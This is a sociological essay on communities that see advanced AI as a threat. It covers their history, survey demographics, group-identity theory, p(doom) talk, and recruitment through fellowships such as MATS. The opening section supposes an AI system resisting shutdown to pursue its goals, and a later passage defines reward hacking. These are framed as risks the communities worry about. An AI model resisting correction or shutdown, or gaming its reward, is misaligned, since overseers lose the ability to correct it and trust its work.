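# Identity and community among people who see advanced AI as a serious threat

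## The communities worried about advanced AI: who they are and how they began

Since about 2000, people who think advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe have been finding one another, first on mailing lists, then on forums, in research institutes, inside AI companies and lately at street protests. They form several communities that overlap a good deal. Outsiders tend to group them together as "the AI safety community" or, less kindly, "doomers", a label for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely.

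Members of these communities fear that people could lose control of advanced AI. AI companies are trying to build systems that do most intellectual work better than people can. Engineers train such a system on data and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they have no complete way to check what it has learned to aim for. If its aims differ from what its makers wanted, and it is much more capable than they are, they may be unable to correct it, because a system can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* treats the mathematician Norbert Wiener as an early source of the worry. He warned in 1960 that as machines improve, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Some members picture a sudden takeover, while others expect a slower decline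 in which misuse and accidents accumulate until society can no longer recover.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but never again control their own affairs would count. Members of these communities often state their p(doom), meaning their own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. These estimates are less exact than they look because people differ over what counts as doom and by what date, so two people who both answer "10%" may disagree about a lot.

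### Five groups that outsiders run together

The rationalists are a movement that grew from two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Their stated aim is to reason better by holding beliefs with explicit degrees of confidence, changing them as evidence comes in, and learning about common errors in human judgement. AI risk was a concern from the start because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, was already working on it. But many people in these circles are not very worried. Astral Codex Ten, a well-known rationalist blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, surveyed its readers about existential risk from AI in early 2025. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 43% were somewhat or extremely worried, 22% were neutral, and 35% were not very worried or not worried at all.

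Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Its early work focused largely on charities in poor countries. Many members came to AI through longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) cites a Politico reporter's judgement that nearly all effective altruists believe, to varying degrees, that AI threatens the human race. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) reports that around 70% of the roughly 1,850 people who answered these questions in the 2024 EA Survey rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% rated global health and poverty just as high. Asked to divide up EA's resources, they gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to causes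 that help people alive now or soon, and 24.3% to animals. Someone can believe in the threat and still put global health first, so the reporter may be right about belief, but these priorities make it hard to call EA an AI movement.

Professional AI safety researchers work at companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies, and their number has grown fast. Some study alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), while others work on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained model) or control (limiting the damage a misbehaving system can do). Many came through EA or LessWrong, others through ordinary careers in machine learning. People disagree about what the term "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad conception that includes any harm from AI, against a narrow one limited to catastrophic harm from future systems. It argues,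 partly on practical grounds, that a field with the narrow focus would probably prevent less harm, and that companies could use that focus to talk about safety while resisting regulation. On the broad conception, a researcher who studies biased hiring software works on AI safety. In practice, that researcher more likely belongs to the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as bias and surveillance, and "the AI safety community" usually means the networks of researchers, funders, forum users and advocates organised around severe risks.

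Protest groups such as PauseAI want companies or governments to halt or slow the race to build more powerful AI systems. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a rally outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and argues that the safety field may need a broader base to achieve its goals. The protesters and Anthropic come from closely related communities. In *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist writing, Han recalls that attentive readers of the rationalist blogs could almost watch the people who became Anthropic coming together.

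The largest group is surely the worried people who belong to no community. In the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, 68% of about 1,500 respondents were somewhat or extremely worried that AI would take over many jobs. But someone who worries about job losses may have no view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

The 2024 LessWrong census gives a rough measure of how these communities overlap. When asked whether they considered themselves effective altruists, 26.0% of respondents said yes, 30.6% "sorta" and 43.4% no. For membership of the AI alignment community, the split was 23.8%, 28.8% and 47.3%. Only 15.4% worked or studied in AI. Hardly anyone in the general population would say yes to either membership question, so the overlap is substantial. But most respondents did not give a full yes to either one, so a LessWrong user cannot be assumed to be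 an effective altruist or an alignment researcher.

### From mailing lists to a public worry

In the 1990s transhumanists, who hoped that technology would lift the limits of the human body and mind, argued about superhuman machines on mailing lists such as Extropians. One of these transhumanists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, when he was about twenty. At first he wanted to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, but within a few years he decided that it would probably go badly unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where academics studied the same questions.

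Overcoming Bias began in 2006 as a group blog about errors of judgement, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main voices. Yudkowsky's long series of essays from those years, which readers call the Sequences, became the movement's founding texts. In 2009 he started LessWrong as a separate forum, and according to Han, several of its best writers left within a few years to start their own blogs. Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction, finished in 2015, in which Harry thinks like a scientist. In the 2024 census, it was still the most common answer to how people had found LessWrong, at 21.9%.

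Effective altruism took shape around 2010, much of it at Oxford, and people moved easily between the two movements. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to readers who didn't follow online forums. Two years later, machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task its designers intended. Researchers could work on any of the five without accepting the claims about superintelligence, which probably made the subject easier to take up in an ordinary computer science department. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats *Concrete Problems* as the step from philosophical concern to a technical programme, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise dates the formal field to the mid-2010s.

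In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had given large sums to EA and longtermist causes that year, went bankrupt. ChatGPT was released later that month, and people no longer had to imagine a machine that could talk in order to worry about one. Posts about AI risk on LessWrong shifted towards dangers that people could already test, such as a chatbot helping somebody write malware, though most writers still discussed the older scenarios too. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Frazier judged a year later that it had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow the industry. By 2026 concern about AI was widespread among people who had never heard of LessWrong or similar blogs.

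*Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up a 2024 argument by the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL and trace them back to the eugenics tradition. The mailing lists show the transhumanist part of this lineage clearly enough. It is less clear how much the lineage reveals about people who joined in 2023 because a chatbot alarmed them. Present members may not share the ideas their communities grew out of, so finding out what they believe requires asking them.

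### Who answers the surveys

Joining the AI safety community involves no formal steps; Frazier compares membership to calling oneself a progressive or a conservative. With no membership list to sample from, the available data come from open questionnaires that the communities run on themselves. Writers still quote the 2023 LessWrong census, although there is a later one with half as many respondents. For Astral Codex Ten, the number of respondents comes from the blog's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), and the other figures come from the comparison with the General Social Survey. Its author warns that he produced the comparison largely with AI-written code and that readers should be suspicious.

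| Measure | LessWrong 2023 | LessWrong 2024 | Astral Codex Ten 2025 | EA Survey 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 558 | 279 | 5,975 | 2,078 |
| Age | median 29 | median 31 | mean 37.6 | median 31 |
| Men | 89.3% (assigned male at birth) | 91.6% (assigned male at birth) | 87.8% | 68.8% |
| White | 78.9% | 77.9% (non-Hispanic) | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Religion | 67.1% atheist | 64.4% atheist and not spiritual | 77% atheist or agnostic | not asked |

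The typical survey respondent is a secular white man of about thirty with a degree, often in computing. About half of the 2024 LessWrong respondents live in the United States. Half of the Astral Codex Ten readers surveyed hold a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14.3% of American adults. Almost 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Effective altruism is less male than the rationalist movement, with 26.3% women.

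They lean left politically, with a libertarian minority that is larger among the rationalists. In the EA Survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 4.5% on the right and 7.3% as libertarians. On LessWrong, 36.4% chose "liberal", 27.5% "libertarian" and 17.8% "social democrat".

These survey results are hard to generalise because each survey reaches only people who visit a particular site or read a particular newsletter, and the enthusiasts among them are the ones who complete a long form. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 27.1% of respondents had written a post that made the site's front page, which cannot be true of its readers in general. The organiser called this an obvious selection effect. The problem is worse for optional questions. Only 66 of the 279 respondents gave an IQ score, so their average of 137 reflects who chose to answer more than it reflects LessWrong users as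 a whole. Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the EA Survey, acknowledges that nobody knows the true make-up of the EA community, so nobody can check whether its sample is representative.

The 70% share who rank AI near the top is probably too high for everyone who would call themselves an effective altruist. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer the survey, and Ballan reports that engagement is by far the strongest predictor of priorities, with highly engaged people rating AI risks higher.

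Small changes from year to year in these surveys mean very little. The LessWrong census fell from 3,083 respondents in 2016 to 279 in 2024, but the organiser attributes the latest drop largely to a busy December in which he promoted it less. A rise in median age from 29 to 31 could easily come from a different few hundred people responding. Astral Codex Ten's public data round ages to the nearest ten years to protect privacy, so the median age of 40 calculated from them is accurate only to the nearest ten years. Large gaps are more reliable, because it would take a very strange pattern of refusals to make an evenly mixed readership appear nine-tenths male. The surveys all recruit through rationalist and EA channels, so we can't learn much from them about protest groups or unaffiliated people.

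### Why scholars speak of an "epistemic community"

An epistemic community is a network of people who share values and methods of producing knowledge, and who claim authority on a policy question. The term comes from political science, where a standard example is the atmospheric scientists who pressed governments to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the term to AI safety and examined four of the community's activities: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another. Members work out what to believe in the same places where they meet, so building the community is largely the same work as producing its knowledge.

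Belonging to the epistemic community therefore takes more than agreeing that AI is dangerous. A retired engineer who has reached that conclusion is outside the community if she has no use for its methods. These include numerical forecasts, long forum posts with public arguments underneath, and prizes for the best essay on a hard question. Many academics would not accept some of these as evidence. The term "epistemic community" also fits because members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues expect this to keep their ideas in the debate whatever happens to any one institution.

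The ozone comparison is imperfect because the atmospheric scientists had scientific standing before they took up a cause. The AI safety community, as *Whose Safety?* points out, developed mainly outside the academy and so had to find other grounds for its authority. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights from Ahmed's study the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the resulting risk of a monoculture in which everybody makes the same mistake because everybody learned from the same people. It proposes turning informal habits of sharing into firm rules on documentation, so that outsiders can check the claims.

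Frazier thinks the charge of insularity is overdone, since the community includes computer scientists and law professors, people in many countries, and even some who would lose money if regulators listened to them. Critics cited in *Studying People to Study AI* say that close ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made members think alike and kept other voices out. On members' backgrounds, the surveys support the critics more than Frazier. The community does include different professions, but this protects against shared error only if the law professors and computer scientists reached their views separately, and they may well have read the same forum.

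Ahmed and colleagues studied what they call core sites, where one would expect a community to look most coherent. It looks much looser among the wider readership of its blogs, which is a good deal larger than the epistemic community itself. Most of the Astral Codex Ten readers who answered the 2025 survey did not describe themselves as worried about existential risk from AI, and nearly half of the respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey did not consider themselves even loosely part of the alignment community.

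## How worry about AI becomes a group identity

People who become convinced of the case for AI risk usually join these communities later, in small steps. Somebody reads an argument in a book or a blog post and finds it convincing. Her friends don't want to talk about it, so she finds a forum or a local meetup where people do. The people there have a name for themselves, and after a while she either uses it or has to explain why she doesn't. She picks up their vocabulary, their favourite essays and their habit of putting percentages on beliefs. At some point she starts to think of colleagues who call AI risk science fiction as outsiders who don't get it, rather than as colleagues with a different opinion.

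Social psychologists have studied steps like these in other groups since the 1970s, but hardly at all among people worried about AI. Nobody seems to have published a study that measures how strongly rationalists, effective altruists or AI safety researchers identify with their groups. Any account of the process therefore has to rely mostly on theory from research on other groups, supplemented by what members write about themselves.

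### How little it takes to make a group

Much of that theory goes back to experiments on English schoolboys. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested whether people would favour their own group when they had nothing to gain from it and no quarrel with the other group. According to *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned the boys to groups at random, but told each one privately that he was, say, an "overestimator" or a member of the "Klee group", and let him think this depended on his answers. The dot experiment involved 64 boys, all from one school, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, and the painting experiment involved 48, according to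 a companion page.

Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and never gave anything to himself. He had to pick one pair of payments from a scale. On one scale, a member of his own group got 7 and a member of the other group got 1 at one end, both got 13 in the middle, and his own group got 19 and the other 25 at the far end. The boys tended to choose less money for their own group and much less for the other, although choosing 19 and 25 would have earned their own group the most. Tajfel and colleagues found that the boys' attempts to create the largest possible gap between the groups had the clearest effect on the payments, while the total payout had no significant effect. Fairness also influenced the choices.

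Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, used these results to support what became social identity theory. They defined social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. They assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that groups have good or bad associations, and that people judge their own group by comparing it with particular other groups. If so, people will look for comparisons that favor their own group, as the boys did with money, the only thing they had to compare.

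The theory applies only when people see themselves as members of a group, and a label from outsiders is not enough. The situation must also offer something on which to compare the groups, and the other group must seem worth comparing with. Often that is a similar group. In one of Turner's experiments, 144 male undergraduates worked on a discussion task in groups of three, and on some measures they were more biased against a similar group than against a dissimilar one. For people worried about AI, this would suggest rivalry with others who think about AI for a living, and little with people in unrelated professions.

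Critics objected that the boys may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Putting somebody in the Klee group and handing him a booklet about Klee and Kandinsky groups is a strong hint. Tajfel and Turner replied that very few participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those who did didn't always act on it. They added that even if hints were responsible, we would still need to explain why they produce competition so much more easily than cooperation. That seems a fair reply, but the explanation could lie in what a particular culture teaches about groups, as Tajfel and colleagues had themselves suggested in 1971. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a later study that gives this some support, since it found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, but to different degrees.

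A review of four decades of experiments on group favouritism found that it grew when people believed they had chosen their group or that its members shared a common fate, and shrank when researchers stressed egalitarian values. Members of the AI communities chose their groups. The finding about common fate applies less clearly, because they say they share their fate with everyone on Earth, including people who mock them, and not just with other members.

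Otten (2016) traces a second theory, self-categorisation theory, to the same experiments. Turner and others developed it in the 1980s to explain how people think when a group is on their mind. People can think of themselves as individuals, as group members or as human beings, and they move between these as the situation changes. An alignment researcher may think of herself as a daughter at a family dinner, but as an alignment researcher on a panel opposite a man who calls AI risk a marketing trick. On the panel, her colleagues will probably seem more like her than they did at dinner. She also starts to take her cues from her idea of a typical alignment researcher.

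In this theory, the typical member of a group is the one with the highest score, who need not be the average member. A member's score is her average distance from the outsiders divided by her average distance from her fellow members. The table shows the scores for an invented group of three people with p(doom) figures of 20%, 40% and 60%.

| Member's p(doom) | Score when the outsiders are at 0% and 10% | Score when the outsiders are at 95% and 100% |
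| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.50 | 2.58 |
| 40% | 1.75 | 2.88 |
| 60% | 1.83 | 1.25 |

When the group argues with sceptics, the member who puts the chance of doom at 60% is its most typical, slightly ahead of the member in the middle. When it argues with people who think doom is nearly certain, the member at 40% becomes the most typical and the one at 60% the least, even though nobody in the group has changed their mind. If the theory is right, the people a group argues with help determine which of its members the others take as a model.

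### Groups built on an opinion

The communities concerned about AI risk formed around a shared view, unlike Klee and Kandinsky groups, which are artificial, and many of the groups psychologists study outside the laboratory, such as nations, which people are born into. Bliuc, McGarty and colleagues (2006) studied opinion-based groups in *Opinion-based group membership as a predictor of commitment to political action*. Earlier research had found that how strongly people identified with a group was a surprisingly weak predictor of whether they intended to take large-scale social action. Bliuc and colleagues suspected that researchers had often asked about the wrong group. Students disagree about war, for example, so knowing how strongly someone identifies as a student doesn't help much in predicting whether she will march against one. How strongly she identifies with the war's opponents would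 be a better measure.

Two studies, one in Romania and one in Australia, had 101 participants each. Identification with an opinion-based group was an excellent predictor of participants' political intentions, particularly when the questions also covered how certain they were of that identity. The samples were small, and people do not always act on their intentions.

In their later article *Collective action as the material expression of opinion-based group membership*, McGarty, Bliuc and colleagues warn against confusing a social category with a psychological group. The Americans who told the General Social Survey that they worry about AI taking jobs form a category, but few of them are likely to think of the others as "us". People who call themselves rationalists and meet other rationalists every week are a psychological group. McGarty and colleagues see much collective action, which would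 include protests against AI companies, as the point where an opinion-based group takes solid form. They also conclude that such groups do best when they present themselves as aligned with a dominant and well-liked category, such as a nation. This is harder for a group with a lot of private jargon.

Researchers could repeat the work of Bliuc and colleagues with people worried about AI without much difficulty. They could ask forum users how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how strongly they identify with other people who expect one, then see which answer better predicts who donates, changes jobs or protests. The closest existing data come from the communities' own surveys, which mostly ask whether people accept a label. Many respondents hedge even on that question, as the "sorta" answers in the LessWrong census show.

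### Taking a name, or refusing one

Effective altruists had found one another and set up two organisations before they had a word to call themselves. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts how, in October 2011, the philosopher Will MacAskill emailed the team at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he had co-founded, to say they needed a name for someone who lived the way they were trying to live.

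In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Toner (2014) advised people not to call themselves "effective altruists". To a stranger, "I am an effective altruist" sounds like a claim to be unselfish and good at it, whereas feminists and environmentalists can name themselves after their cause without boasting. The label also invites questions that Toner thought unproductive, such as how much a person must donate to qualify. She preferred phrases like "aspiring effective altruist", and a reader proposed "do-bester". Neither replaced the original, and people now use "EA" as a noun for the person as well as the movement. "Rationalist" can likewise sound like a claim to be more rational than everybody else, so some rationalists put "aspiring" in front of it.

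Other people stay close to effective altruism without calling themselves effective altruists. *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good* (2022) is a forum post by someone who had spent a year in close contact with the movement and used the description "EA-adjacent". A person who uses that phrase lets insiders know that she has met effective altruists and read their arguments, but she doesn't have to answer for them. Tajfel and Turner predicted that when a membership reflects badly on people, they will either leave the group or try to raise its standing. "EA-adjacent" lets people drop the label and keep their friends. That probably appealed to some in the weeks after FTX collapsed, when the post appeared, though this is a guess about their motives. People also have other reasons for refusing the label. In the comments under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, one reader explains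 that he doesn't consider himself an effective altruist because of the movement's strong association with atheism. He still strongly supports slowing down artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) "before it kills us all".

"AI safety" is an easier label to accept because it names a field of work. Someone can say she works in AI safety, as she might say she works in aviation safety, without implying that she gives away part of her income. The term may also have kept more of its standing in the industry. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has spent long stretches among San Francisco's AI subcultures, told Qureshi in a June 2026 podcast interview that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She said technical safety work had suffered less, partly because eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton had warned about AI.

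People whom others call doomers sometimes use the word themselves. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy writes matter-of-factly about "AI doomers" for Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. One person in the article, Matthew Gray, is on the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong. Gray has multiple sclerosis and jokes about not worrying much where it will lead, because "I'm pretty sure the robots will kill me first". The joke is for people who already take the threat from AI seriously, and someone who doesn't might not realise it is a joke.

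### Learning the manners

New members pick up a way of talking along with the beliefs. Han lists some of the rationalist vocabulary: "updating" for changing one's mind, "inferential distance" for the gap between what a speaker and a listener already know, and "ugh field" for a subject somebody avoids thinking about because it feels unpleasant. Some of this vocabulary has spread across Silicon Valley. Writers in the community often open a post with its "epistemic status", a line on how confident they are, a habit that Scott Alexander's earlier blog made popular. The community also has an unofficial reading list, which includes *Impro*, a book on improvisational theatre, and James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*.

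These habits began as tools. An epistemic status line, for example, helps readers judge how seriously to take a post. But because the habits take time to learn, they also show who has put in that time, and a newcomer can copy the form without doing the thinking behind it. Han complains that members who parrot the terms have drained them of meaning, and compares the result to a fandom in which everyone wants Alexander's approval. Han is a former enthusiast who had grown bored, so some of this may be disappointment. His case also shows that a person can follow the ideas without joining the group, since he read the Sequences and followed the blogs for years but never went to a meetup or considered himself a member.

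The p(doom) figure has moved furthest from being a tool to being a sign of group membership. Nicole Levin, who had worked at an AI startup in Silicon Valley for almost a year, writes in CTech that asking for it began as a joke on forums and is now a casual way to start a conversation at parties. At the party she describes, the ten people who shared the house all worked in technology, most of them in AI. At a gathering like that, an answer of 1% would show familiarity with the local conversation just as well as 50%. The question seems to show who belongs to the AI scene, but it may reveal little about who is worried.

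*Stop talking about p(doom)* claims that many people now give a high probability of AI catastrophe to show that they belong. If so, members have a reason to raise their estimates that has nothing to do with evidence. The post offers no data for this claim, and its author gives its epistemic status as "Complete speculation". A reader objects in the comments that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone is a far stronger sign of membership than any number.

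Comparing p(doom) figures can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Another commenter imagines a conversation between Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose is about 5%. Both expect that people will probably survive but lose control of their future. Alice counts this as doom and Bob doesn't, so their figures put them in opposite camps even though they expect the same outcome.

The last step is seeing people as camps. Tajfel and Turner placed social behaviour on a scale from dealing with each other purely as individuals, as old friends nearly do, to dealing with each other purely as group members, like soldiers in a battle. Nearer the group end, people treat outsiders as interchangeable and behave more uniformly towards them. In the p(doom) post, the author worries that opponents will treat "doomers" as a single group and dismiss all of them as soon as one makes a bad argument.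 Yet a few paragraphs earlier, the same author describes "the e/acc crowd", meaning effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, as people who misunderstand probability because it suits them. Some of them may well do so, but the post discusses them only as a group, so readers can't tell which of them reason badly.

### A group that distrusts identity

Many members of these communities would say that they know all this and try to avoid it. They often cite *Keep Your Identity Small*, an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2009). Graham asked why arguments about religion and politics go so badly on internet forums when arguments about JavaScript mostly don't. He argued that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. He rejected the explanation that religious and political questions have no definite answers, because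 some do, such as what a new policy will cost, and people fight about those too. He wrote that "the more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you," and advised people to let as little as possible into their identity.

Graham allowed one possible exception in a footnote, writing that it may be worth thinking of oneself as a scientist, because a scientist is committed only to following the evidence. He compared this to putting a sign in a cupboard that says the cupboard must stay empty. Toner made a similar argument about effective altruism five years later. She argued that feminism and libertarianism are answers to questions, whereas effective altruism is the question of how to do the most good with the resources one has. On this view, the favoured causes are best guesses, so members should want to hear that some other cause is better, and nobody has to believe anything in particular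 about AI to belong.

Fodor (2019), in *Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question*, replied that effective altruism does have ideological commitments. People who ask its question already assume that very different causes can be compared in value and that the aim is to produce as much good as possible. A Marxist would ask which social systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them. Fodor added that effective altruists rely on experiments, mathematical models and abstract philosophy, and largely ignore sociology, ethnography and historical case studies. They also favour certain answers, especially ones about new technology.

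AI safety was Fodor's main example. The usual case for it was that experts take the danger seriously, the stakes are enormous and few people work on it. Fodor built parallel cases for overthrowing global capitalism, finding out which religion is true, and preparing for the depletion of natural resources. When he searched the movement's forum, "resource depletion" returned nothing, and "religion" returned the demographic survey and one article about cooperating with religious organisations. He complained that hardly anyone had bothered to give reasons for ranking these causes below AI safety. There may be good reasons, and Fodor did not argue that the causes are better. His argument about how the movement picks its subjects is hard to answer, but it weakens Toner's essay less than it seems to, because she had already explained in the comments that she wasn't offering a formal definition. She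 was trying to change how people felt and thought about the movement.

Whether or not effective altruism is an ideology, a rule against labels can itself work as a label. If it does, members should recognise the rule as theirs, and people who accept it should feel closer to the group. There is some evidence of both. *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good* mentions how frequently members cite the "question (not an ideology)" line, and adds that in the author's own experience the movement was mostly a community built around an ideology. Toner's essay advises people not to call themselves effective altruists, yet a later reviewer recalls that it "certainly helped me to feel like I belonged" when they were new and unsure about the movement's conclusions. On LessWrong, a reader of *Keep Your Identity Fluid*, a post that builds on Graham's, describes following the advice as installing a mental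 program: "Monitor group affiliations with potentially mind-killing emotional attachments". "Mind-killing" comes from Yudkowsky's early essays, so the reader is using the group's own vocabulary to warn against group attachment.

This is consistent with self-categorisation theory. If the typical member of a group thinks for herself, the members who identify most strongly with the group should be the keenest to say that they think for themselves.

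But the norm isn't unique to these communities. Graham was writing from the start-up world and thanked Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, for reading a draft. Plenty of programmers who have never heard of effective altruism would agree with him. The advice may also work. The same LessWrong reader found that attachments had loosened since adopting it, and a group that keeps reminding its members to welcome criticism could well end up less partisan than one that doesn't. A few forum comments can't settle this. Researchers would have to measure how strongly people identify with a group, comparing those who accept the norm with those who have never encountered it, and then see which of them change their minds more readily when the evidence changes.

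In 2021 and 2022, effective altruists were still discussing on their forum what reservations people had about identifying as effective altruists, and whether they should use the name at all.

### Effective altruists in London

Outside researchers have rarely observed in person how worry about AI becomes a group identity. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott write in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that critics have attacked effective altruism's philosophy far more than scholars have studied its practice. The UCLA Bedari Kindness Institute describes a doctoral project in anthropology that is meant to examine how the movement's worldview takes hold and how people convert to it.

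One ethnography exists. For the unpublished dissertation *Radical consequence and heretical knots*, Artus (2018) observed and interviewed members of the London effective altruism community. The dissertation deals with giving much more than with AI, so it is better evidence about how people become effective altruists than about how they come to fear AI. A forum user who recommended it wasn't sure how much of the London community Artus had captured.

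The members Artus studied seem to have learned how the group expected them to feel as well as how to behave. A member he calls Claire tried to keep emotion out of her ethical decisions and relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she ever could. Others used emotion on purpose, for instance by watching videos of factory farms when their motivation ran low. One member described giving to an ineffective local charity as a guilty pleasure, like buying an ice cream. Most people would be proud of that donation, so feeling guilty about it suggests that the member had absorbed the group's standards quite deeply.

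Artus argues that effective altruists care a great deal about people, despite the common charge that they don't. But he says they often work out what would help most before they let themselves feel much about it. They can always give more, so the demand on them never ends.

Artus describes a volunteer, whom he calls Sarah, who had almost fully committed to the group before she thanked its members for their time and left. She found the group elitist and disliked having to think of its members' giving as a kind of tax. But Artus suggests she left because she didn't want to become the person the movement showed her she could be, rather than because of any one thing the group did.

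## Recruitment, careers and funding

Sarah gave up some companions and a cause when she left the effective altruists in London, but someone who leaves the AI safety community after a few years may also give up her salary. Between reading her first book about AI risk and receiving her first pay cheque, other people select her several times, and each time she has more to lose by changing her mind.

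Ahmed and colleagues begin their study of the community with an imagined computer science student at an American university. She wonders about the ethics of what she is learning to build, joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums and decides to work on risks from AI. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the forums. Real recruits take much the same route, and they now often receive funding for parts of it.

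### From a first book to a first job

Many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with shaping their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Anyone can read the book, but few people will finish it unless they already enjoy its way of thinking. Other people enter the field through nonfiction. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed lists the books that became the community's canon: *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Most of the people she and her co-authors saw joining had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from physics and philosophy.

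The next step may be a student group. Almost anyone can join one, so the organisers influence the outcome mainly through what they ask people to read. Newcomers also find company there. Ahmed thinks one of the biggest things people want from these communities is to talk about AI risk and be taken seriously. Since 2019 she has met people who wear effective altruism merchandise but say they don't really identify as effective altruists and just like the community. Student group members also hear about the fellowships and boot camps that come next.

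The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours tells readers to compare problems by how important they are, how much progress is possible and how few people already work on them. Its job board lists vacancies by cause, and for AI risk these have included posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. The people who run the board decide which jobs count as reducing the risk, including some at companies that are building the technology. Ahmed points out that the case for working on AI safety used to rely on the field being neglected, which is hard to claim now that it has so much money. Anyone who follows the advice consistently has to ask whether the next recruit would contribute as much as the early ones did. That may be true if the problem is big enough, but it needs a new argument.

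Insiders have a different complaint about the advice. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that 80,000 Hours features researchers and academics at the expense of people who start organisations. It blames a culture in which rationalists admire "wizard power", such as doing original research, more than "king power", such as assembling and leading a large group of researchers. Newcomers who are good at managing people may conclude that the field doesn't need them.

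Selection gets much harsher at the fellowship stage. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, refers newcomers to two programmes, MATS and SPAR, which pair them with mentors for a first research project. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Each MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors. Each research stream used to review its own applicants, but MATS began reviewing them centrally in summer 2026. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, the programme welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they reason well and show promise, and it looks for people whom the usual routes might miss.

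MATS says fellows in summer 2027 will receive $19,200 for a little under twelve weeks, free housing and food, and $24,000 to spend on computing. The summer 2026 program offered $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Fellows probably benefit most from their mentors, who may work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a safety non-profit and may one day be hiring. Fellows who do well can apply for six more months of funding, and later for another six. MATS decides based on the mentor's evaluation and its own review of the proposed research, and in recent cohorts it accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied.

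MATS reports that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. More than 200 have gone to employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, according to *Apply to MATS 9.0*. These figures don't show how many would have ended up there without the programme, since people apply because they already want this kind of work. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. MATS acknowledges that the 123 people who answered its 2025 alumni survey were mostly the engaged and successful ones, and that their answers about what the programme did for them are subjective.

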